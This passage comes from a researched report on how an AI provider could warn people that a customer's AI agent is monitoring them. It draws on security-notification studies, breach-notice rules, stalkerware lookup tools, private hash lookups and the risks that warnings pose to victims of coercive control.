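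A provider would also have to repeat the check with every messaging company. The IETF has twice looked for a more general method. Its first scheme, ENUM, would have listed the internet services attached to a phone number in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. A 2001 analysis titled *ENUM* points out that the scheme had to authenticate the number's holder, and that the source of that authentication changed whenever a customer switched carriers.

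A newer IETF group, More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI), began work in 2023 on letting users of different messaging services write to each other. Part of that work is finding which service can reach the holder of a given phone number or email address, preferably without revealing to everyone who asks which apps that person uses. By 2025 the group had drafted requirements for this lookup but had not finished a protocol. Even with a finished protocol, a provider that found an account would still have to establish whose it was.

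### What happened when researchers wrote to strangers

The best evidence on unsolicited notices comes from computer security. Researchers who scan the internet find thousands of faulty websites and have to warn people who have never heard of the researchers. According to the abstract of *Make notifications great again*, senders may not find the right recipient, and recipients may distrust, overlook, ignore or misunderstand the message.

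Website operators are easier to reach than private individuals, whose addresses can't be guessed from a convention. Many domains accept mail at conventional addresses such as "abuse@" or "webmaster@". Soussi, Korczyński and colleagues tested 4.6 million domains and found that "abuse" was the most used of these, at 68%, though the contact address in a domain's technical records worked better.

In 2016, Li, Durumeric and colleagues reported in *You've Got Vulnerability* on messages they had sent to thousands of network operators about vulnerabilities. Emailing the contacts in public registers directly and including the details in the message worked best, but most recipients did nothing, and reminders did not help. In the most successful group, about 18% had fixed something after two weeks. Translating the message into German or Dutch seemed to make it less effective. Some recipients suspected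 phishing because they had not expected an American university to write in their language.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) covered more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. Of the 35,832 reports sent, recipients opened only 2,064, or 5.8%. About 40% of the faults were fixed once an owner had read the report, so the main obstacle was getting reports read.

To find out where warnings fail, Stock and colleagues emailed the operators of more than 20,000 websites in 2017. Each site had either an outdated version of the publishing software WordPress or a publicly readable folder of source code. Every address they tried bounced for 13% of the source-code sites and 15% of the WordPress sites. One group of emails contained an image that showed when somebody opened the message. In that group, somebody opened the email for at least 32% of the source-code sites and 27% of the WordPress sites, but only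 26% and 15% of those readers, respectively, went on to the full report.

By the end, operators had fixed about 24% of the notified source-code sites, compared with 13% of a group that received no message. For WordPress sites, the figures were 17% and 14%. Spam filters are part of the reason more sites weren't fixed. Only 10% of sites whose mail went to Google showed any sign of opening the message, compared with 45% for Microsoft.

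The researchers then tried other channels on sites that had shown no reaction. The table combines both types of fault.

| Channel | Sites contacted | Opened the report | Then fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 46 | 8 (17%) | 4 |
| Letter | 67 | 10 (15%) | 6 |
| Facebook or Twitter | 91 | 12 (13%) | 4 |
| Form on the website | 69 | 8 (12%) | 5 |
| Email to an address found by hand | 91 | 0 | 0 |

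The groups are too small to rank the first four channels. Still, a second email to a better address achieved nothing, while switching to a different channel reached some people. The work took about 60 hours, and the researchers concluded that the gains did not justify the effort. A provider writing to a few people in serious danger might reasonably decide that they do.

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, had much more success. They looked for German websites that broke data protection rules by using Google Analytics without shortening visitors' IP addresses. German law requires nearly all website owners to publish current contact details, and three researchers independently copied these from each site. As a result, only 3.5% of emails and 5.8% of letters came back, although spam filters may have silently removed more emails.

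The researchers varied the channel, the sender and how they described the problem. These are the shares of owners who had fixed the problem after about five weeks, before any reminder.

| What varied | Version | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Letter | 44% |
| | Email | 34% |
| Sender | University law group | 45% |
| | Private citizen | 40% |
| | University computer science group | 39% |
| Description | Breach of the GDPR, with possible fines | 50% |
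| | Breach of the GDPR | 43% |
| | Harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |
| No message | | 7% |

By the end of the study, 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those who were not notified. Mentioning fines made more difference than the choice of sender. A private citizen with a new email account did about as well as a university's computer scientists, so an institution's name matters less than one might expect. In *Effective Notification Campaigns*, a set of slides on the study, Maass (2021) asks whether the legal framing causes too much stress. That is a serious objection to frightening an outsider into action, especially if she would be safest doing nothing until she has taken advice.

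### How far these results apply to private people

The delivery rates do not apply to outsiders, because the German owners had to publish an address for this kind of correspondence and most outsiders have published none. A provider would have to guess, buy or infer an address, so it should expect more undelivered messages and many more that reach the wrong person.

The repair rates are even less informative here. An operator could confirm the fault in minutes and fix it by changing a setting, but an outsider cannot see into the principal's account, and a sensible response may take weeks and leave nothing a researcher could measure. But a person may care much more about someone watching her than about a setting on her website, so she might be more likely to read the notice, yet still be unable to do anything about it.

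One small study, *Call Me MayBe* (2013), did involve phoning individuals, whose mobile numbers were visible on Facebook or Twitter. The callers explained where they had found the number and what a fraudster could do with it. Two people who had meant to share their numbers only with friends and relatives decided to remove them. Another person phoned his service provider to check the warning, and it confirmed how much the callers could do with the information they had. Someone who does not use an AI agent's platform could check a notice this way only if a company they already dealt with knew about it.

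The finding most likely to apply to notices about AI agents is that people distrust unexpected warnings. If trained administrators mistake genuine notices for fraud, there is little reason to think other people will do better.

### Why a genuine notice looks like phishing

A notice to an outsider would resemble a phishing message, which typically comes from a stranger, contains alarming news and asks the reader to follow a link quickly. The outsider has no relationship with the sender, the news is bad, and she needs some way to learn more. Including personal details would not prove that the notice is genuine, because in the profile case the provider would be quoting public posts that any fraudster could also read.

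Some operators surveyed by Stock and colleagues found it hard to tell real notifications from phishing or sales pitches. Fourteen responses mentioned an unfamiliar or unproven sender, and one person "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Others distrusted the link. Ten found the message in their spam folder. One recalled bug hunters who had hounded them for payment, and another said that many supposed alerts were veiled sales pitches.

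Putting the full details in the email instead of linking to them may help, but the evidence conflicts. Li and colleagues got their best results this way, whereas the 2016 study of 44,000 websites found lower repair rates when its emails contained all the details. Long messages may also look suspicious or trigger more spam filters.

Digital signatures did not help either. Stock and colleagues signed one set of emails with a valid certificate. Among the source-code sites, 22.5% of operators who received the signed version fixed the fault, compared with 25.8% of those who received the same text unsigned. A signature proves which address sent a message, but it doesn't help the recipient judge whether to trust a university or AI company she has never heard of.

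### Proof without an account

Apple avoids most of this difficulty with its threat notifications, which recipients can confirm by signing in to their accounts. It also promises that its emails will never ask them to click a link, install an app or reveal a password. Any provider could make the same promise, but people who don't use its platform have no account where they could confirm the message.

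The German experiment suggests letting recipients check the claim itself rather than who sent it. Maass and colleagues built a public web tool that tested any site for the fault, and presented it as unconnected with the sender. About 47% of notified owners appear to have used it, including 68% of those who fixed the problem. The nearest equivalents are finding the tag in the tag case and trying the door in the lock case. In the profile case an outsider can't observe anything herself, so she has to rely on the provider's word and needs to know that the message really came from the provider.

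One solution is to send a notice that contains a reference code but no link, and that tells the recipient to find the provider's website on their own and enter the code there. People already do something similar. In the German study, 32 recipients asked whether the message was authentic, and they often looked up a different address or telephone number for the sender instead of using the one they were given.

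The codes would have to be long. If 100,000 six-digit codes were in use, one random guess in ten would be valid. With ten random letters and digits, about one guess in 37 billion would be. The website should confirm only that the provider sent a notice, because anyone who intercepts the message also has the code. The scheme works only if the recipient can find the real website, which is easier when the provider is famous than when it is a small company whose agent runs under another firm's brand.

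She would probably find the notice more convincing if it came through a company she already uses. Stock and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Google warned the owners of hijacked websites through Search Console, its service for people who run websites, and about 80% of them took action. The channel does not fully explain that response, because the owners had a visibly hijacked site and a strong reason to repair it. But they could sign in and see the warning in a familiar place. For someone in the profile case, the equivalent is a message inside the social network whose posts the agent is reading. A phone maker or mobile carrier could do the same for its own customers if it trusted the AI provider enough to pass the notice on.

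### Fake notices

Once people know that AI companies send such warnings, scammers will imitate them. Princeton University's page describes a similar trick with phone numbers. An attacker pretends to be the carrier, tells a new subscriber that her number is "part of an ongoing investigation on the previous owner", and asks her to change it so that he can take it over. A criminal could similarly write to someone that an AI agent is tracking them and that they must install an app to stop it.

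A notice sent from a genuine address can still be false. In November 2021, a hacker exploited a flaw in an FBI web portal to send many thousands of false cyberattack warnings from a real FBI address. The emails passed the usual technical checks and falsely named a security researcher as the attacker. A forged notice could likewise tell an outsider that an innocent colleague or relative is watching her.

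An abuser who only wants to frighten his ex-partner can send her a fake notice, in the name of a well-known AI company, saying that somebody is tracking everything she does. This is free and requires no AI agent. She may change her phone, stop posting or move house because of surveillance that does not exist. A reference code would expose the forgery if she knew that real notices always carried one and felt calm enough to check.

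A customer could provoke a real notice by giving an agent a woman's name, writing instructions that sound as threatening as possible, and waiting for the provider to warn her. Checking the notice's code on the website would not expose this, because the code would be valid. To make this harder, a provider could have a person review each case before sending a notice, limit how many notices one customer's tasks can generate, and describe what the agent did instead of repeating what the customer asked for. Review takes time, though, and someone in real danger may not be able to wait.

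Too many notices can do as much harm as forged ones. Corallo (2024), in *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, complained to other network operators that automatic reports based on poor criteria had flooded abuse-reporting addresses. Large hosting companies could no longer investigate the reports properly, and many of the senders did not answer questions. If providers wrote to everyone named in an agent's task, including every job applicant, supplier and dinner guest, people would soon start deleting the notices unread.

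## Public notices and private lookups when there is no address

Organisations that lose people's data often have no working address for some of those people. Breach laws let these organisations make a public announcement instead, called a *substitute notice*. An AI provider could do the same for outsiders it cannot find, or it could let people check whether an agent has acted on them.

### Announcements instead of letters

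Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital or insurer that discovers a data breach must write to every affected patient within 60 days. The US health department's *Breach Notification Rule* explains what to do when contact details are missing or out of date. If this is the case for fewer than ten patients, the organisation may telephone them or find another way to write to them. For ten or more, it must either post the notice on its home page for at least 90 days or place it in major print or broadcast media where those patients probably live. The posting must be "conspicuous", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). The organisation must also run a free telephone line for at least 90 days, where callers can learn whether the breach involved their data. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the organisation must also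 alert prominent media there, even if it has everyone's address.

Article 34 of the EU's GDPR requires a controller to tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead use a public communication or similar measure that informs them just as effectively. The article doesn't specify a minimum number of people or a posting period, and it doesn't require a telephone line.

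The American rule specifies where the notice must appear but not how many patients must see it, so a hospital can comply without reaching anyone. The European test depends on whether the notice is effective, but the regulation does not explain how to measure that.

An agent that does what its principal asked has not caused a data breach, so these laws are only a model for notifying outsiders, and a poor one. A former patient who hears that her old hospital has lost its records can guess that the news concerns her. But an outsider has no reason to visit the provider's home page, and an announcement that some customers had used agents to monitor other people could concern anyone. Publishing the names of the people monitored would make the notice more specific, but it would also reveal them to neighbours, employers and the principals.

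The telephone line is more promising because each caller gets an individual answer. But callers have to tell a stranger who they are, and the person answering has to verify their identity. Online lookups have the same two problems.

### Looking up a phone after a stalkerware leak

*Stalkerware* is software that someone hides on another person's phone to read their messages and follow their location. Its makers protect the stolen data badly. Whittaker, in *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, counts at least 26 operations that have been hacked or have exposed data by mistake since 2017. Whoever receives such a leak has a list of victims, most of whom don't know anyone is spying on them.

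In June 2022 a source gave the news site TechCrunch files from the servers of TheTruthSpy, a stalkerware network. The files included about 360,000 identifiers of phones and tablets that the network's apps had infected, according to TechCrunch's *Inside TheTruthSpy, the stalkerware network spying on thousands*. That August the site launched a free lookup tool, explaining that the list did not contain enough information to identify or notify the devices' owners (TechCrunch, 2022).

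According to the digital rights group EFF, a user of the tool first finds the suspect phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset, or its advertising ID, which apps use to recognise a device. She then enters that code into the tool on a different device, because the spy may be able to see what she does on the suspect phone. The tool shows that the phone matches the list, probably matches it or does not match.

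TechCrunch had other information it could have used. The leak contained the email addresses of about 337,000 customers, but they had signed up to spy, so writing to them would have warned the spies instead of the victims. The wider database also held text messages, contacts' names and detailed locations, from which a determined reader could probably have identified many victims. Security researcher Jeremiah Fowler did this for one person in 2026. FutureFive's *Celebrity stalkerware leak exposes private messages online* (2026) reports that he found 86,859 images captured from a European celebrity's device and warned the victim using phone numbers visible in them. Doing the same for 360,000 devices would have meant searching the private messages of hundreds of thousands of people.

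A direct warning might also have been dangerous. In *Stalkerware Vendor Hacked*, a piece about a leak from another spying app, LetMeSpy, Schneier (2023) points out that alerting victims often means alerting the stalker. A text message sent to an infected phone could appear on the stalker's dashboard before the victim had read it. The lookup avoids this because TechCrunch sends nothing to the infected phone, although the victim still has to search somewhere the stalker cannot see.

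A "no match" result does not rule out stalkerware, because the tool covers only TheTruthSpy and related apps, and only devices in the leaked data. The original list ended in April 2022, and TechCrunch did not extend it until February 2024, when it added about 50,000 devices (TechCrunch's *TheTruthSpy spyware found on 50,000 Android devices*). Until then, anyone who checked one of those devices would have received a falsely reassuring result. A match does not show whether the spyware is still on the phone (the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *TechCrunch builds spyware look-up tool for Android devices*, 2022).

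Removing the spyware probably alerts the person who installed it, so EFF advises users who find it to make a safety plan before deleting it.

TechCrunch's announcements give the number of devices on the list but not the number of people who looked theirs up, so readers cannot calculate what share of victims the tool reached. People who already suspected spyware or happened to read about the leak were the most likely to use it.

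### Who may search

*Have I Been Pwned*, a free service run by the security researcher Troy Hunt, tells people which data breaches have exposed their email address. For most breaches, anyone can search for any address. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists an exception for 87 "sensitive" breaches, where exposure could harm the people in the data. To see results from these, users must show they control the address by opening a message sent to it.

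Hunt created this category in 2015 because of the breach at Ashley Madison, a dating site for extramarital affairs. Hunt (2026) recalls in *Who Decides Who Doesn't Deserve Privacy* that churches searched the data and contacted the spouses of parishioners, and a radio station invited listeners to check whether their spouse was in it. Some of the people exposed had never joined, but somebody else had registered with their address. A list of people whom agents have monitored would need at least as much protection, and would contain mistakes for similar reasons.

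The sensitive category includes several stalkerware breaches. The Spyzie breach of February 2025 exposed almost 519,000 customers' addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Spyzie Data Breach*. A woman who wonders whether her husband bought the software cannot look up his address, because the rule that would protect her if her own address leaked also protects him. Hunt defends the rule by arguing that an address in a breach does not prove what its owner did, so a public search could condemn an innocent man. That seems right for a public website, but it makes the lookup of little use to Spyzie's victims.

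A few victims of another company, SpyX, could find their own details in its data. SpyX could monitor some iPhones by signing in to the target's Apple account, so it stored those targets' email addresses and passwords (Have I Been Pwned's *SpyX Data Breach* (2025)). CyberInsider's *SpyX spyware breach exposes thousands of Apple iCloud passwords* reports about 17,000 such logins among 1.97 million records.

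Email verification may not protect these victims, because someone who knows a woman's Apple password may also be able to open her email. Mozilla runs a similar service, Mozilla Monitor, and acknowledges on its *Ashley Madison* page that only the user can see a sensitive result "unless someone else has access to your email account". This kind of access is a common form of abuse. In a German survey described in *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), staff at shelters and counselling services reported that abusers signed in to women's accounts far more often than they used trackers or stalkerware.

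### Searching without revealing what you search for

Someone who checks an email address in the ordinary way discloses it to the service. Disclosing a password would defeat the purpose of checking it, so the user's device sends Have I Been Pwned only the first few characters of the password's hash, a scrambled code. Hunt's *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy with Padding* gives the example of "P@ssw0rd", whose hash begins 21bd1. The service receives those five characters and returns the remainder of all 528 hashes on its list that begin with them. The device looks for the rest of its hash among the results, so the service never learns which hash the user was checking.

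An AI provider could do the same with phone numbers. Suppose there are 10 billion possible numbers, and the provider knows that its customers' agents have acted on the holders of 2 million of them.

1. The provider hashes all 2 million numbers and files them by the first five characters of each hash. Each character can take 16 values (0 to 9 and a to f), so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible prefixes.
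2. A woman enters her number in an app on her phone. The app hashes it and sends the first five characters, say 7c1e9, to the provider.
3. The provider returns the rest of every hash filed under 7c1e9. On average there are 2,000,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or about two.
4. The app compares these with the rest of her own hash and tells her whether one matches.

About 9,500 possible phone numbers (10 billion ÷ 1,048,576) share her prefix, so the provider cannot tell from the prefix alone which one she checked.

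In practice she is less well hidden. If she is American, only about 820 of the country's 860 million numbers in use would share her prefix. The provider also sees her internet address, which may reveal roughly where she is. If her town has one in a thousand of the country's numbers, the provider should expect fewer than one other local number to share her prefix, and could often guess hers. Li, Pal and colleagues found a similar weakness with passwords in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019). They simulated an attacker who knew a person's username and had seen the prefix of the password that person checked. If the password had not leaked before, the attacker guessed it within 1,000 attempts in 71% of cases, 12 times as often as without the prefix.

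A shorter prefix hides the user among more people, but the provider has to return more records.

| Characters sent | Possible numbers sharing the prefix | Affected numbers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 9,500 | about 2 |
| 4 | about 153,000 | about 31 |
| 3 | about 2.4 million | about 490 |

Have I Been Pwned had about 500 million passwords when Li, Pal and colleagues wrote, so a five-character prefix returned a manageable few hundred results. For a list of 2 million phone numbers, a three-character prefix would return about as many. A provider that used five characters for such a list would save a few kilobytes but reduce its users' privacy.

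The size of the reply can also reveal the answer. With five characters, about 15% of prefixes would have no affected numbers, so someone watching the connection could recognise an empty reply as a "no" without decrypting it. Cloudflare's *Pwned Passwords Padding (ft. Lava Lamps and Workers)* describes how Have I Been Pwned adds dummy entries to prevent this. Padding would not stop an abuser who controls the home router from noticing that she had visited the site.

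Services already use this method for identifiers as well as passwords. Google's password checker sends the first 16 bits (four characters) of the hash of a username, according to *Might I Get Pwned* (2021). Have I Been Pwned now also lets software search for email addresses by partial hash, according to its *API Documentation*.

### Why hashing does not protect the people on the list

Sending a prefix protects the person who searches, but it does much less for the other people whose hashed numbers come back in the reply, because phone numbers are few enough for someone to try them all. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues compiled a list of all 118 billion mobile numbers worldwide that could be registered with a messaging app. An ordinary graphics card could hash all of them in under 150 seconds, so the 10 billion numbers in the example would take about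 13 seconds. Someone who queried each of the million or so prefixes could therefore collect all the hashed numbers in the system and recover the originals.

Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, have warned companies against describing hashed phone numbers as anonymous for the same reason. A longer hash would not help, because an attacker would still have the same set of phone numbers to try. The problem is less serious for leaked passwords, because the breached data is mostly public already and the password service stores no names with them. A list of people under surveillance, however, would reveal new information about identifiable people.

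One response is to use a deliberately slow hash, which Li, Pal and colleagues recommend along with query limits. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try 10 billion numbers, though a thousand processors could finish in 12 days. But the delay would barely affect a man who wants to know whether his ex-partner is on the list, because he has only one number to test.

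A better response is to scramble each phone number with a secret that only the provider holds, as in the private matching used for messaging contacts. Nobody without the secret could then reverse the records offline, and every guess would require a query that the provider could count and limit. The protection would still depend on effective limits. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) recounts that researchers were already checking which numbers were registered on WhatsApp in 2012. Hagen and colleagues later checked 10% of American mobile numbers on WhatsApp and all of them on Signal within a few weeks. No reasonable limit would prevent a stalker from looking up a single number.

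To stop the abuser, the provider has to make users prove that they control the phone number, for instance by entering a code sent by text. But the provider then learns the number that the hash prefix was meant to hide, and the text may appear on a phone that the abuser can read. The provider could instead ask the woman's mobile carrier, which already knows her number, to confirm that she controls it without revealing it. That would require a more complicated system, and the carrier would learn that she had used it.

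A lookup is riskier here than for leaked passwords because the result can inform the wrong person. If the principal could search for his ex-partner's number and got a match, he would learn that the provider had noticed what his agent was doing. He could then move to another provider or confront her. Even if he cannot run a search, he may see that she has run one. *Spyware / Stalkerware Overview*, a safety guide for victims, advises people to assume that an abuser can see anything they do on a monitored device, including a search for help.

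### What an outsider could search for

A phone number is useful only if the agent's task includes it. TechCrunch's tool suggests another approach, because it uses a device's identifying number and doesn't require anyone to know who owns the device. A similar tool for agents would need an identifier that both the provider and the outsider have.

In the lock case, this could be the lock's serial number, if the tenant can read it and the agent's connection to the lock reveals it. In the car case, it could be the vehicle identification number, but this is often visible through the windscreen, so any passer-by could check whether an agent was watching the car. The husband could check too, and because he is a registered user of the car's app, he would pass most tests of whether someone controls the car.

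In the profile case, the obvious thing to search by is the woman's social media account. She could sign in to prove it is hers. The search would have to specify the network as well as the username, because someone else may use the same name on another site. Have I Been Pwned warns that, for this reason, people who search for a username may see breaches at sites they never joined.

In the tag case, the ex-partner has no identifier to search for, because the agent may see only coordinates and she has no serial number until she finds the tag. She could in theory search for places she has been, but she would have to send the provider a record of her movements.

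### Covid warnings that needed no search

All these lookups depend on people suspecting something and deciding to check. Apple and Google's *exposure notification* system, released in May 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic, had phones do the checking automatically. It warned people that they had been near someone who later tested positive, even a stranger.

1. Each phone created a random key every day and used it to generate short codes, which it broadcast over Bluetooth and changed roughly every 15 minutes.
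2. Other phones with the system switched on recorded the codes they heard and kept them for about two weeks.
3. Someone who tested positive could agree to upload their recent daily keys, and the health service published them.
4. Every participating phone regularly downloaded the published keys, regenerated the codes and compared them with those it had recorded.
5. If there was a match, the phone used signal strength and duration to estimate the risk, and warned its user if the risk was high enough.

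Each phone did the matching, so the health service did not learn who had met whom. Publishing the keys was much safer than publishing hashed phone numbers because each key was a random 16-byte value. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, far too many to try, and no directory links them to people.

The best-known measurements come from the app for England and Wales, launched in September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, found that about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. By the end of 2020, the app had sent about 1.7 million warnings, or 4.2 for each infected user who agreed to share their keys. About 6% of the people warned later developed symptoms and tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers.

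The researchers estimated the number of infections prevented in two ways. A model based on the warnings gave 284,000, while a comparison of neighbouring areas with different levels of app use gave 594,000. The second figure is more likely to be distorted by other differences between the areas, such as how cautious their residents were. Neither method could directly measure whether people stayed at home after a warning, but both suggest a substantial benefit from warnings that did not require a name or address.

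The system worked only if both people used the app. If 28% of people use an app and mix at random, both people will have it in about 8% of encounters (0.28 × 0.28). Doubling the number of users would quadruple that share. But friends and relatives often make similar choices, so the real share was probably higher. The infected person also had to get tested and agree to share the keys.

Most people who tested positive had no reason to hide it from the strangers they had sat beside, and the warning did not name them, but a man who uses an agent to follow his ex-partner would not want her to be warned. Location trackers don't need his cooperation because the manufacturer makes the tag broadcast a signal that her phone can detect. In the profile case, there is no such signal.

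## When a notice endangers the person it is meant to protect

A notice can reach the right person and still harm her. The danger is greatest under *coercive control*, a pattern of surveillance, threats and restriction that one person uses to dominate another. A controlling husband might check his wife's phone, keep the family's money in his own name and decide which friends she sees. An agent that tells him where she drives gives him more control, and he may well see any message that warns her about it.

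A warning can harm a woman whose husband is using an AI agent to monitor her. If he reads it or notices a change in her behaviour, he may realise that somebody has discovered the surveillance, and become more violent or switch to a method that is harder to detect. She may also act on the warning without support, by confronting him or by leaving the same night with no money and nowhere to stay.

### When the person tracking her is close

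Delano and colleagues illustrate these dangers with the composite cases in their threat model. In one, the victim of a jealous partner gets an alert but cannot find the tag in the car, so they know about the tracking but cannot stop it. If they go to a police station or a domestic violence agency for help, the partner could see the visit through the tag.

Another victim works in a restaurant, and their partner works for a technology company. The partner insists on checking the victim's phone and computer for "dangerous apps", hits the victim when angry, and threatens to tell the victim's conservative parents that the victim is gay and to report the victim to the immigration authorities. An advocate at a domestic violence programme mentions an app that scans for tags, but the victim is afraid to install it because the partner would see it. The victim next visits the programme while the partner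 is working late, and the partner still knows where the victim went. Even an accurate alert on this phone would be unsafe, because the partner could see it.

An abuser can also use a child to track a victim. In another case, a parent leaves an abusive partner and moves to an apartment two towns away. The two meet at a playground so that the parent who left can see the children. That parent arrives early and leaves last to avoid revealing which bus they take. But the former partner hides a tag on one of the children, and two days later is pounding on the apartment door. Delano and colleagues point out that a child may not realise what an alert means. A child might also mention it to the parent who planted the tag.

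An alert that works as intended can still fail if the recipient has nobody to discuss it with. In the threat model, one student finds a classmate's tag in their backpack and accepts the classmate's explanation that it fell in by accident, while a second tag remains hidden in the student's car.

### How often abusers can read a victim's messages

To show how easily abusers get into victims' devices and accounts, Delano and colleagues report that, in one study, 72% of survivors had been forced or coerced to share passwords, 41% had a live-in abuser who went through their device, and 67% had an abuser who broke into their accounts remotely. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), the original study, does not contain these percentages. It gives counts of participants, who were 39 survivors and 50 professionals who work with survivors in New York City.

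| What participants described | Participants | As a share of 39 | As a share of all 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims sharing passwords with an abuser | 28 | 72% | 31% |
| An abuser who lived with the victim going through their device | 16 | 41% | 18% |
| An abuser "hacking" into accounts | 26 | 67% | 29% |

The threat model's figures match the counts divided by 39, as if only survivors had answered. But the counts evidently include professionals, since other counts in the study reach 47 and 49, and several supporting quotations come from case managers. The wording also differs, because the 28 participants described victims whose partners had persuaded them to share passwords while the relationship was still good, and the threats came later.

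Freed and colleagues counted the people who raised a subject in focus groups and interviews, so the lower percentages don't measure how common these abuses are either. A survivor who did not mention password sharing may still have experienced it, and a social worker who mentioned it may have been thinking of dozens of clients. All the survivors were women, and only one said she still lived with her partner.

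The study is better evidence of how abusers get access, which usually takes little technical skill. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a shared mobile plan. The person who pays for such a plan may receive bills that list the victim's calls and texts. A notice sent to the wife's own number could therefore alert her husband, even if he never touched her phone.

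### Safeguards and their limits

An abuser who glances at a screen is less likely to understand a neutrally worded notice. For example, a car maker could invite every driver to review who can see the car's location, without mentioning an agent or a spouse. But a husband who had set up an agent would probably be suspicious of even a bland message from its provider to his wife. Vague warnings are also easier for the recipient to dismiss, as people carrying a disguised AirTag did when their phones showed an alert that didn't mention stalking.

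Delaying a notice can hide its connection to what the principal has just asked his agent to do, and it gives the sender time to find a safe channel. But the surveillance continues in the meantime. The abuser in the playground case found the apartment within two days, so a notice that arrived after a week would have come too late.

If the recipient can choose the channel, she can keep the notice away from devices the abuser controls. She might prefer a call at work or a letter to her sister's address. But the sender has to contact her once to offer the choice, and the abuser could intercept that first message. A phone maker or mobile carrier could let all its customers register a safe contact in advance, but this would help only those who had registered one, and only if the abuser could not see the setting.

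For the restaurant worker, Delano and colleagues suggest a log of recent alerts that the victim could read by signing in on another phone or computer, so that no warning would appear on the phone her partner inspects. But the log would be only as private as its password, and at least seven survivors told Freed and colleagues that their abuser got into every new account they opened. An outsider would also need a company she already uses, such as the car maker, to host the log. Delano and colleagues want logs that are hard to edit, so that an abuser cannot delete entries and persuade the victim that she imagined them. But she could not delete them either if she feared he was about to look.

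Advice on evidence can stop the recipient from acting in haste. Destroying a tracking tag may also destroy the proof, and Delano and colleagues warn that it could lead an abuser to escalate. But if she leaves the tag in place to keep the evidence, the tracking continues. Notes and screenshots are also at risk. Nine survivors told Freed and colleagues that their abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected. One had kept a journal of altercations on her phone, and her abuser forced her to reveal the password and erased the journal. When the surveillance runs through an AI agent, much of the evidence is on the provider's servers. The provider could preserve those records and tell the recipient how the police can request them, so that she doesn't need to keep copies at home. She would still have to decide whether it was safe to go to the police.

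The provider can also keep its own systems from revealing the notice to the principal. A notice sent by the agent might appear in the husband's task history or sent mail. Sending it from a separate system would avoid this, but he could still work out what had happened if his agent lost access to the car on the day the provider contacted his wife. Freed and colleagues note that removing spyware can trigger more severe violence because it cuts off the abuser's access. They suggest tools that would let a victim keep sending harmless data. A provider that did this would be giving its own customer false locations, and he could discover the deception by driving past the car's reported location.

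### Delivery by an intermediary

None of these safeguards gives the recipient anyone to talk to. An *intermediary* is a third party, such as a victim advocate, health worker or police officer, who delivers a notice for someone else. A good intermediary can see her alone, judge whether it is safe to speak, leave nothing in writing and help her decide what to do.

Domestic violence organisations have long had to contact people whose partners may be listening. They typically ask each client which number is safe, when to call, whether they may leave a message and what to say if somebody else answers. Freed and colleagues took similar care in their research. They recruited survivors with fliers inside New York's Family Justice Centers, which offer legal, housing and other help, so no invitation went to anyone's home. They recorded no names or signatures, and warned participants that taking the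 information sheet home might reveal where they had been. An experienced case worker was available throughout.

These methods work because the client has already come forward, whereas an outsider may not know that anything is wrong. The provider would have to tell the intermediary who she is and what the provider's customer is doing, and the intermediary would then need a way to approach a stranger without her husband noticing. The choice of intermediary also matters, because the restaurant worker, whose partner threatens to call the immigration authorities, already trusts an advocate but might be terrified by a visit from the police.

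Police in England and Wales can already tell someone about a partner's history of domestic abuse under Clare's Law, a scheme that has operated nationally since 2014. Grace writes in *Clare's Law and Human Rights Obligations* that the law assumes a warning will enable, or at least spur, potential victims to act. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the help that follows the warning. The College of Policing's *Victim safety and support* advises officers to update a victim's safety plan as the case develops and to work with independent domestic violence advisers.

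National guidance for a similar scheme covering child sexual offences calls for officers to give the answer in person, even when they have nothing to disclose, according to Surrey Police's *Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme (DVDS) Child Sexual Offences Disclosure Scheme (CSOD) policy*. But Surrey allows digital delivery under certain conditions.

### What HIV partner notification has found

Health services have measured the effects of having an intermediary deliver unwelcome news. In *assisted partner notification*, a health worker asks someone diagnosed with HIV to name their sexual partners. The worker then tells those partners they may have been exposed and offers them a test, without revealing who named them.

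A trial in Kenya between 2013 and 2015 compared having health workers notify the partners of people with HIV with leaving the task to patients. At nine testing sites, health workers contacted partners promptly. At another nine, they encouraged patients to tell their partners themselves and stepped in only after six weeks. If four phone calls failed, the health worker looked for the partner in person. The trial enrolled 1,119 patients and 1,286 partners, as Masyuko, Cherutich and colleagues (2019) report in *Index participant characteristics and HIV assisted partner services efficacy in Kenya*. Prompt notification raised testing among partners four- to fivefold. In the region with the most HIV, the testing rate per patient was 91% with prompt notification and 13% without it.

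The trial's protocol, *Assisted partner notification services to augment HIV testing and linkage to care*, excluded patients at high risk of partner violence, for whom notification was most dangerous.

A later programme run in ordinary clinics counted violent incidents. Sharma, Naughton and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world impact of integrating HIV assisted partner services into 31 facilities*, followed women diagnosed with HIV in western Kenya from May 2018 to March 2020. Existing clinic staff ran the service after three days of training and with continuing supervision. The 1,724 women who took part named 5,137 male partners, and staff notified and tested 4,422 of them (86%). Four in five women chose to have a health worker contact the men directly.

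Over the following 12 months, 25 of the women (1.5%) and seven of the men reported partner violence. Sixty women and ten men said a relationship had ended. These numbers are encouraging, but the programme had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the violence resulted from the notices. It had also used a questionnaire to exclude women at risk of partner violence, and only 27 of those who took part reported ever having experienced it.

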